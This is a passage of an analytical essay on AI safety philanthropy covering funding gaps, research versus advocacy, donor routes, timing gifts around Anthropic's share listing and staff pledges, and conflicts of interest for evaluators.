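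Very small grants take a lot of a large funder's staff time relative to their size. According to the bulletin, about 70 staff work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. If each works 2,000 hours a year, granting $1 billion in a year would mean granting about $7,000 per hour of staff time, seven times Shulman's figure for 2016. At that rate, a $5,000 request would get about 40 minutes. Manifund, which can pay out grants within days, made 234 grants in 2025 totaling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, gave about $400,000 in fast grants to individuals and new projects before announcing plans to give ten times as much.

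Large funders can be fast when the grant is big enough. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after its first conversation with him. Speed leads to some mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes "speculation grants" before its main evaluators have finished, and it paid out about $6.7 million in these grants in its 2025 round. About 9% of that money exceeded what the evaluators later recommended for the same organisations. The Secure AI Project, for instance, received a $520,000 speculation grant and a final recommendation of $383,000. The overall excess seems acceptable if the early money let good projects start months sooner.

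Supporting some work can put a funder's reputation at risk. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, Lightcone appealed to individuals for about $2 million to operate through 2026, saying that institutional funders had withdrawn for political reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank, is a similar case. Good Ventures had stopped funding it by January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for it later that year.

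Funding gaps created by law are likely to last, but a funder can close the others whenever it changes its mind. In 2026, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced a new grantmaking fund, Lightcone Commons, and the bulletin lists Moskovitz among the fund's first backers. A donor who gives to a group because Good Ventures avoids it should check each year whether Good Ventures still does.

### Research money and advocacy money

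*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that research has plenty of money while political advocacy has very little, so individuals should give to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups instead of 501(c)(3) research groups. The research group FAR.AI had recently raised more than $30 million, and MATS, which trains new researchers, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. Of the 158 grants the author found in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund for 2025, only three appeared to be for policy. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government, more than 300 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent.

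The author also argues that lobbying works. In October 2025, the US Senate passed a measure that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. Congress dropped it from the final bill after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. Without laws, AI companies can also ignore what the researchers discover.

The count of three policy grants was too low. A commenter listed five other organisations that had received policy-related grants of over $1 million each from Coefficient Giving in 2025, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The author, who had searched for the word "policy", accepted the correction and added that the post was mainly about 501(c)(4) groups.

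Another commenter questioned whether tax status explains the shortage. Several 501(c)(3)s that campaign on AI risk, such as Palisade Research and PauseAI, are also short of money, because most large funders dislike such campaigning. The author agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than tax status.

Some advocacy groups also have more money than the post's title suggests. Anthropic gave $20 million to start one of the 501(c)(4)s the post recommends. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. Stein-Perlman believed the AI Policy Network already had enough for most of 2026, though he still favoured giving it more.

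Some research is also short of money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 many good ones were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. Research groups that don't fit Coefficient Giving's approach may have very little money, while those it likes probably have enough. In 2026, for example, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users.

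The size of the industry's lobbying budget is little evidence of what an extra dollar would do for AI safety groups. If there were no good lobbyists to hire, more money would achieve nothing, however far behind the groups were. There is some evidence that good lobbyists are available. One commenter in Britain, with five or six years' experience in advocacy and lobbying, had seen only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety in up to a year of looking. But money doesn't guarantee good management. When the Center for AI Policy closed, a sympathetic account attributed the closure to both the high bar that funders set for advocacy and the group's own hiring mistakes.

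The post is probably right that large funders leave more good opportunities unfunded in advocacy than in mainstream research. But some research groups may still be a better use of the next dollar than some advocacy groups. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so the gap may narrow.

### The case for a second Coefficient Giving

The adviser who wants new AI fortunes to create rivals to Coefficient Giving would rather see two Coefficient Givings of the present size in 2027 than one twice as big, even though the total amount of money would be the same.

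Many grantees couldn't replace Coefficient Giving if it stopped funding them, so one programme officer's doubts can decide whether an organisation survives. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If everyone plans around the same funder's opinions, the field loses ideas before anyone applies for a grant. Relying on one funder also leaves grantees exposed if it collapses, as they discovered with FTX. And a single funder is unlikely to be equally good at judging $100,000 and $100 million grants.

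Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that large funders can have blind spots. It admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the foundation backed 16 good projects and 8 bad ones. If a second funder is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently, the two will back 19.2 good projects and 15.2 bad ones between them, on average. The second funder adds 3.2 good projects and 7.2 bad ones, so 31% of the additional projects are good, compared with 67% of the first funder's. This may still be worthwhile if money is plentiful, good projects are rare and very valuable, and bad ones merely waste money.

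The adviser also doubts that one organisation could spend a large, sudden increase in funding. As a rough rule, he is sceptical of any large grantmaker that says it can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing so in AI safety, where its commitments are on track to be almost three times as large in 2026 as in 2025. It will pay some of that money over several years, but the growth weakens his claim that a large funder would leave money unspent.

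Besides the dangers of like-minded staff and harmful grants, he concedes that new foundations might hire staff away from existing ones. Their grants would probably be worse at first, they would duplicate some of each other's work, and two of them might accidentally fund the same budget.

He discloses a substantial conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his argument because of it. His global health fund gives about $3 million a year, and he thinks it could be a major force at $50–100 million. Coefficient Giving says much the same about dependence and blind spots, so those points don't rest on his word alone. It is much less clear that the second funder should be a new organisation, since enlarging Longview or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would bring some of the same benefits sooner.

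### What a donor can do with $5,000 or $500,000

A small donor can't create a second Coefficient Giving, but can choose among several ways of giving that don't depend on its judgement.

| Route | With $5,000 | With $500,000 | What must be true to beat the large funder's marginal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Transformative AI Fund or Lightcone Commons | Longview's Frontier AI Fund | The fund's next grant is better than the large funder's |
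| Regrantor | Part of a regrantor's budget | The whole budget | The regrantor knows good people whom large funders miss |
| Lottery | A 1% chance of directing $500,000 | Little to gain | The winner finds better grants than the large funder would |
| Direct gift | A group with a real match or a known gap | A group that needs a major independent backer | The large funder can't or won't fill the gap |
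| Political gift | One candidate or a 501(c)(4) | A 501(c)(4), a PAC or many candidates | Influence on policy outweighs the lost deduction |

Giving to a pooled fund takes the least effort from the donor. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, highlights Lightcone Commons, which uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of combining several evaluators' judgements and aims to run four rounds a year. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes another option, a fund for global catastrophic risks that directed over $1 million to frontier AI projects in six months. Large funders sometimes support these funds too. If Moskovitz gives Lightcone Commons whatever it needs to reach a target, a small gift only frees the same amount of his money for other uses.

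A donor with $500,000 can also consider private funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $620,000 each. Nearly half the money was still unspent at the end of that period, so a donor who wants their gift spent soon should ask about the fund's current reserves. The fund offers a report on its grants to anyone considering a gift of more than $100,000.

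A regrantor distributes a budget that donors have entrusted to them. Manifund publishes its regrantors' decisions, so donors can read a regrantor's past grants before choosing one. Regranting is the most natural route for a donor who thinks large funders miss unusual people but doesn't know any such people. The regrantor should have contacts or expertise that Coefficient Giving's 70 staff lack, because one who funds the same well-known groups will mostly replace money that others would have given.

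A lottery could give small donors access to advice they can't get now. Suppose 100 people each put in $5,000 and the winner spends the $500,000 over two years, which would meet Coefficient Giving's threshold of $250,000 a year. If the winner gets the usual advice and the claimed multiplier of two to five is right, each entrant's $5,000 does as much expected good as $10,000 to $25,000 of Good Ventures' marginal spending. The 100 people could instead pool the money without a draw and choose one of themselves to talk to Coefficient Giving, but they would have to agree on the grants.

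Direct gifts are most attractive where there is a real match. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $9.7 million as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give. These included $1.39 million of the $1.61 million it recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to AI development. Match rates varied, and examples range from 50 cents to $3 for each outside dollar. Some groups will have claimed their full match by now, so a donor should ask before giving.

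Someone giving $500,000 directly can justify proper research. Mowshowitz tells small donors to do only as much checking as is worth their time, and they can start with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of groups it would have funded if it had more money.

Political gifts have the highest claimed returns and the weakest evidence. A donor with $500,000 could give the maximum to about 71 candidates, if that many were worth supporting, or give without a cap to a PAC. Stein-Perlman's factor of five and Coefficient Giving's factor of two to five use different baselines, and the best 501(c)(4)s may already be among the opportunities Coefficient Giving recommends. The two factors therefore can't be multiplied to estimate that a gift would do 10 to 25 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar.

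A donor with $5,000 who knows US politics and doesn't mind public disclosure can reasonably give to a candidate, because no foundation can make the same gift. Otherwise, a pooled fund with independent evaluators is probably better than a well-known research group. A donor with $500,000 can test the claim of two to five times by asking Coefficient Giving for its recommendations, then asking Longview to assess the same projects.

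## Whether to give before the new AI fortunes are given away

Donations made through any of these routes may soon compete with much more money. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of what they own. If they do, $5,000 may do much less good in 2028 than it does now, so a donor has to decide when to give as well as where.

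### What people have promised and what they have given

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares, worth $112 billion at that price. But in its filing with the US financial regulator, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give, how much or to whom.

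The company has also put 846.8 million of its shares, 5% of the total, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion at the close of trading on 23 November. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it still controls the money, and it has announced no timetable for paying it out. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund could give to non-profits, pay particular groups of people directly and help workers affected by AI. It can't use its shares for lobbying or political campaigns.

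About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they give to charity. It gives three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion. TechCrunch added $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, for a total of $156 billion excluding the founders' pledges. It assumed a share price of about $95. At the 23 November price of $87.64, the same shares would be worth $144 billion.

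Very little of this has reached a working charity:

| Source | Promised | Transferred | Paid to working charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112 billion at the offer price | No public figure | No public figure |
| Public Benefit Fund | More shares if the price rises | About $74 billion, to a company Anthropic owns | No payout timetable |
| Staff | About $23 billion | Some, including gifts in August 2026 | No public figure |
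| Company match | About $53 billion | About $2 billion in October 2026 | No public figure |

The $2 billion comes from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, which found that Anthropic had handed over about 28 million shares to match the August gifts. Given the two matching rates, staff must have donated between 9 million and 28 million shares. These may still be in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Payments from these funds to charities can be slow. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area non-profits, and the first payments, to a food bank and three other local causes, came to $500,000.

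Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, because a "lock-up" agreement binds most shareholders for up to 180 days after the offering. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though they may be able to release some shares after about six months.

The amounts also change daily. The shares began trading at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on the third day. The value of the founders' pledge fell over those days from about $150 billion to $118 billion, a drop roughly 30 times the amount Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

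Founders often keep their shares to keep control of their company, but this reason is weaker for Anthropic's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a special share with no claim on profits gives them jointly 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they should be able to give away ordinary shares without losing control of those votes.

### The case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at SecureBio that looks for new pandemics, usually gives half of his income. Eleven months before the listing, he considered also giving some of his savings, because he thought many of Anthropic's staff shared his charitable priorities and might soon be rich (Kaufman 2025, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*).

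He imagined that other people would give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he had $200,000, he could give it all this year or split it evenly between the two years. Either way, he would give the first $100,000 this year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%. Under logarithmic returns, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as next year.

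The same reasoning gives a simple formula. Suppose a field's yearly funding will grow k times. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar given later will do 1/k as much good as a dollar given now. But a donor who waits can invest the dollar and learn more about where to give it, so that it counts for R dollars. If the investment grows by 20% and better choices add 25%, R is 1.2 × 1.25, or 1.5. A dollar given now then does k/R times as much good as a dollar saved:

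| Growth in yearly funding (k) | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Twofold | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Fivefold | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 9.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Giving early is better whenever k is larger than R.

Kaufman's advice looks good a year later. The main AI safety funders gave about $500 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so k was about 3.5. With an R of 1.1, a dollar given in December 2025 did about 3.2 times as much good as one saved for a year, if returns are logarithmic and the forecasts for 2026 hold. Most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving, not from Anthropic's staff, but some of it may reflect the wealth Kaufman had in mind. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization wanted to spend faster partly in response to the expected growth in giving.

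A donor deciding now needs to know how much further funding will grow. At the offer price, the pledges by founders and staff, with the company's match, come to about $178 billion. The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety groups, so the following figures leave it out. They assume that existing funders keep giving $1.8 billion a year:

| Share of the pledges paid out each year | k if a tenth goes to AI safety | k if a third goes to AI safety |
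|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.3 |

AI safety would need another $7.2 billion a year, or 4% of everything pledged, for k to reach 5. With an R of 1.5, the figures in this table imply that a dollar given now is worth 0.8 to 2.9 times as much as a dollar saved. The case for hurrying is weaker than it was in December 2025 because much of the growth has already happened.

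Some advocates of early giving rely less on diminishing returns. One of them, who works on AI safety policy and communications, argued in 2026 that money could buy things then that it would not be able to buy in 2028, because politicians were still forming their views on AI, researchers needed time to train, and an organisation might need years to earn officials' trust. One of the writer's deadlines, the congressional elections of November 2026, has since passed.

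The same writer expects new large funders to start by choosing among existing organisations. Whoever pays for a group's first year can therefore influence where much larger sums go. Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to start a group that has a one in five chance of later attracting $5 million. If that $5 million does 10% more good there than it would elsewhere, the extra good is worth $500,000, and a one in five chance of it is worth $100,000. The gift produces this benefit only if the group wouldn't have started without it.

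Kaufman also favours gifts that prepare an organisation to use more money, because he has found that programmes take time to expand. GiveDirectly, for example, can send cash only to people with mobile phones. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the charity has secured investment this year to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15, so it can reach more people if donations rise.

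### When the money may not come

Using the average forecast for k can make early giving look better than it is. Suppose funding is equally likely to grow tenfold or not at all, and R is 1.5. A saved dollar will do 0.15 times as much good as a dollar given today if funding grows, and 1.5 times as much if it doesn't. The average is about 0.83, so giving now is about 1.2 times as good as waiting. Putting the average k of 5.5 into the formula would wrongly give about 3.7.

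Savings are worth even more if funding might fall. If there is a 70% chance that funding grows fivefold and a 30% chance that an AI crash halves it, a saved dollar does about 1.1 times as much expected good as a dollar given today. This assumes the savings would survive the crash, so they shouldn't be in technology shares.

When Kaufman wrote, one reader saw a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. It has since listed, but the price could still collapse, and people could still change their minds about giving. Another reader observed that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, as saying that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's founders to keep their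 promises eventually.

The founders and staff also have a financial reason to wait. According to figures Protos collected, Anthropic's shares were worth $25.91 in February 2026 and sold for $83 in November. Holding them for those nine months gave an R of 3.2, not counting anything the holder learned about charities. By comparison, the 3.5-fold growth in AI safety funding in 2026 made early giving only about 1.1 times as good. Nobody should expect the shares to triple again, but people who think the market undervalues their company will be reluctant to part with them.

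Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. If the value of a dollar falls with the square root of the field's funding, the formula becomes √k/R, and the advantage at k = 5 and R = 1.5 drops from 3.3 to 1.5. If it falls faster, with the square of funding, the advantage rises to about 17. A little evidence supports the slower decline. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff, and its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. One of its staff judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same, whereas logarithmic returns would have cut it by about 70% if the whole field's funding had grown at that rate. The grantmaker was judging their own team's work, but the judgment fits with the complaint that good projects were waiting for someone to assess them.

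Growth will also differ between groups. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects the charities preparing for this money to differ from those that gained from earlier fortunes, because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism and its interest in overlooked causes such as wild animals. Within AI safety, according to Transformer, the money will probably favour alignment research, evaluations of AI models and practical work on governance, and probably little will reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want to halt AI development. Another of Kaufman's readers says that much of the pledged stock can go only to 501(c)(3) charities, so lobbying groups may receive less of it.

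A donor who supports a research group that Anthropic's staff already like should therefore use a high k, and has the best reason to give soon. For a campaign against AI companies, k may stay close to 1. The coming wealth is then not a reason to give to the campaign now, though there may be other good reasons, such as a vote in Congress.

Organisations also prefer predictable funding. A group that receives $200,000 this year and nothing next year may have to lay off the person it just hired. Kaufman assumes that larger gifts will replace his, but expected funding can disappear. When FTX collapsed, people who had left their jobs to start AI safety projects had to compete for much less money than they had expected. A donor can reduce this risk by giving the full sum now and agreeing that the group will spend it over two years, so that it can offer a longer contract.

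Donors may lose little by waiting a few months. The staff's shares are mostly locked up until spring 2027, so their money can't much reduce the value of a gift made in January or February. By the summer, donors will know more about how quickly the new money is moving and which groups are getting it. A donor who has found an organisation that needs to hire in January should still give now, because a later gift can't make up for the lost months.

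### Patient and impatient funders

One of Kaufman's readers thought the biggest funders should already have dealt with the problem. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell could move money from years when an extra dollar does little to years when it does more, until moving it no longer helped. If they had done this well, a sharp fall in the good an extra dollar does from one year to the next would be surprising.

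The economist Philip Trammell has studied a related problem, in which funders support the same cause but differ in how much they value earlier results. In the simplest versions of his model, impatient funders pay for the early work and patient funders save their money for later.

To see why, suppose two funders have $100 million between them to spend now or later, with logarithmic returns and no investment growth. The patient one values good done now and later equally, so it wants the cause to have $50 million in each period. The impatient one gives later good a third of the weight, so it wants $75 million spent now and $25 million later. What happens depends on who has more money:

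| Patient funder has | Impatient funder has | Spent now | Spent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $40 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $60 million | $40 million |

In both cases the impatient funder spends everything now. If the patient funder has $60 million, it adds $10 million now and saves the rest, which produces exactly the spending schedule it wants. If it has only $40 million, it saves everything, but the cause still gets more money now than the patient funder would like.

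Suppose a small donor is also choosing when to give $5,000. If the patient funder has $60 million, the timing makes no difference, because the funder responds to an early gift by spending $5,000 less now and $5,000 more later. If the patient funder has $40 million, it is already spending nothing now and can't cut back in response, so giving early moves $5,000 of spending from later to now.

Coefficient Giving resembles the patient funder with $60 million, since it gives every year and has large reserves. If it adjusts its plans when others give early, a small donor can do little to change when Coefficient Giving's regular grantees get money. But it doesn't seem to have smoothed its AI safety spending very well, given how fast that spending grew in 2026. It also can't smooth the income of groups that it refuses to fund or has never assessed. The best candidates for an early gift are therefore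 groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't support but the new donors probably will.

Anthropic's staff have to be patient funders, because most of their shares are locked up. A donor who cares most about the next two years can spend now and leave later years to them. One who cares equally about every year has to consider how quickly other donors will spend. If most donors empty their accounts in 2026 and the new money doesn't arrive until 2029, an extra dollar could do the most good in 2028.

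Staff who want to give sooner could borrow against their future giving or swap donations with someone who has cash. For example, a donor who usually supports malaria charities could give $100,000 to AI safety this winter, and an Anthropic employee could give $110,000 to malaria charities next summer in return. Each cause gets its money when the donor who favors it thinks it is needed, and malaria charities get $10,000 more. The donor with cash bears the risk that the employee won't pay, which is a reason to swap only with someone trustworthy.

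### Too few people to make the grants

Someone has to choose the recipients before this money can do good. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion and GiveWell $418 million, though these totals overlap because Coefficient Giving funds some of GiveWell's grants. If Anthropic's founders and staff paid out 5% of the $178 billion each year, they would add about $8.9 billion, more than six times the two organisations' combined total.

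If both organisations doubled their giving every year, it would rise from about $1.4 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in 2026, $5.7 billion in 2027 and over $11 billion in 2028. Few large grantmakers have grown that fast for so long. The adviser who wants rivals to Coefficient Giving notes that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present level of giving, and he doubts that either organisation could grow fivefold within two years.

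The shortage of grantmakers is worse in AI safety. A Coefficient Giving employee estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously assessing grants in the field. If 60 people had to give away another $3 billion a year, each would be responsible for an extra $50 million a year. They could make larger grants to well-known groups, but returns are likely to diminish fastest there.

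This lowers the value of a gift that displaces a large funder's money. The hopeful donor in the earlier table valued each dollar given at 0.92, assuming a 90% chance that the funder would spend the freed money in time. If a long queue reduces that chance to 30%, each dollar is worth 0.44. The danger is similar to that of the never-spent fortune considered earlier, but here a shortage of staff causes the delay. Todd's argument that displaced money does about as much good elsewhere will become less convincing if fortunes grow faster than the number of people able to give them away.

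The same shortage makes a small donor's judgement more valuable. A donor who finds a good group that nobody has assessed can fund its first few months and tell larger funders what they have learned. Sharing that information may do more good than the $5,000.

Hiring would ease the shortage, and Coefficient Giving can easily afford the salaries, but it has had difficulty finding qualified senior people. Small donors can't fix that with money, though some of them could take the jobs.

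### Thousands of medium-sized donors

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them made the estimated $23 billion in pledges, the average pledge is about $8.7 million, or $29 million with the company's match. Pledges vary widely because early employees own far more than recent ones, and former staff may have made some of them. Still, many of these people will fall within the $100,000 to $100 million range that Shulman thought best for a donor.

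In 2016, Shulman saw a gap between one enormous foundation and many small donors. A few hundred careful donors with $10 million each would fill much of that gap. A small donor would then gain less by entering a $100,000 donor lottery, because many other people would already be looking for the grants a winner might have found.

Whether this happens depends on how the new donors choose their grants. They have demanding jobs, and many will want someone else to choose for them. Berger says he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", but it already seeks donors who give at least $250,000 a year. If 500 employees all follow its advice, they will add hardly any independent judgement to the field.

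Even donors who choose for themselves may make similar choices. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. People who work at the same company and read the same forums are likely to overlook the same projects. A small donor with different friends or a different profession may still find good projects that they missed.

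Charities will also compete for the new donors' attention. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects medium-sized donors to matter a great deal to animal charities. He told the Associated Press that his group was approaching Anthropic's staff slowly because future billionaires would soon receive many requests for money. He thought relationships with the staff's philanthropic advisers might be more important.

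### Taking money from the companies under study

The conflict of interest that keeps METR from taking the OpenAI Foundation's money also applies to Anthropic's wealth. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in the company review its claims. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the writing of that policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

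Groups have different rules about this. According to Transformer:

| Group | Policy on money linked to AI companies |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from leading AI companies and, at present, from their employees |
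| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from employees |

The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, and its own funders include Coefficient Giving, Longview and Kaufman, so the publication has some stake in the subject.

Refusing corporate money doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company's staff can give instead. Suppose an employee owns $20 million of Anthropic shares and pays for a tenth of an evaluator's budget. If a critical report lowered the share price by 10%, the employee would lose $2 million. The employee may be honest and want the report to be as critical as the evidence requires. But the evaluator's managers will know who pays them, and outsiders will have reason to wonder whether the money affected the evaluator's conclusions.

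An evaluator's conflict of interest also depends on the form of the gift. An evaluator that receives Anthropic shares and keeps them has a direct interest in the company's success. Selling them immediately removes that interest, although the donor's remaining shares still create a conflict. A pooled fund with independent managers would put more distance between the evaluator and the donor, particularly if no single company's staff supplied most of the fund's money. But giving through a fund would still break a strict rule against money from AI companies unless the fund kept that money separate.

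Groups that criticise AI companies face a different difficulty because they may receive less money than other groups even if nobody pressures them. The companies' employees may sincerely prefer research that makes AI safer without slowing their company down, and fund it generously.

Small donors without ties to AI companies will therefore remain useful to evaluators and critics after the new money arrives. Other funders could reduce this advantage by moving their own money from groups that Anthropic's staff support to groups that can't accept the staff's donations. Unless they do, a dollar given to METR should keep its value for longer than one given to a research group popular with Anthropic's staff, so METR's supporters have less need to hurry.
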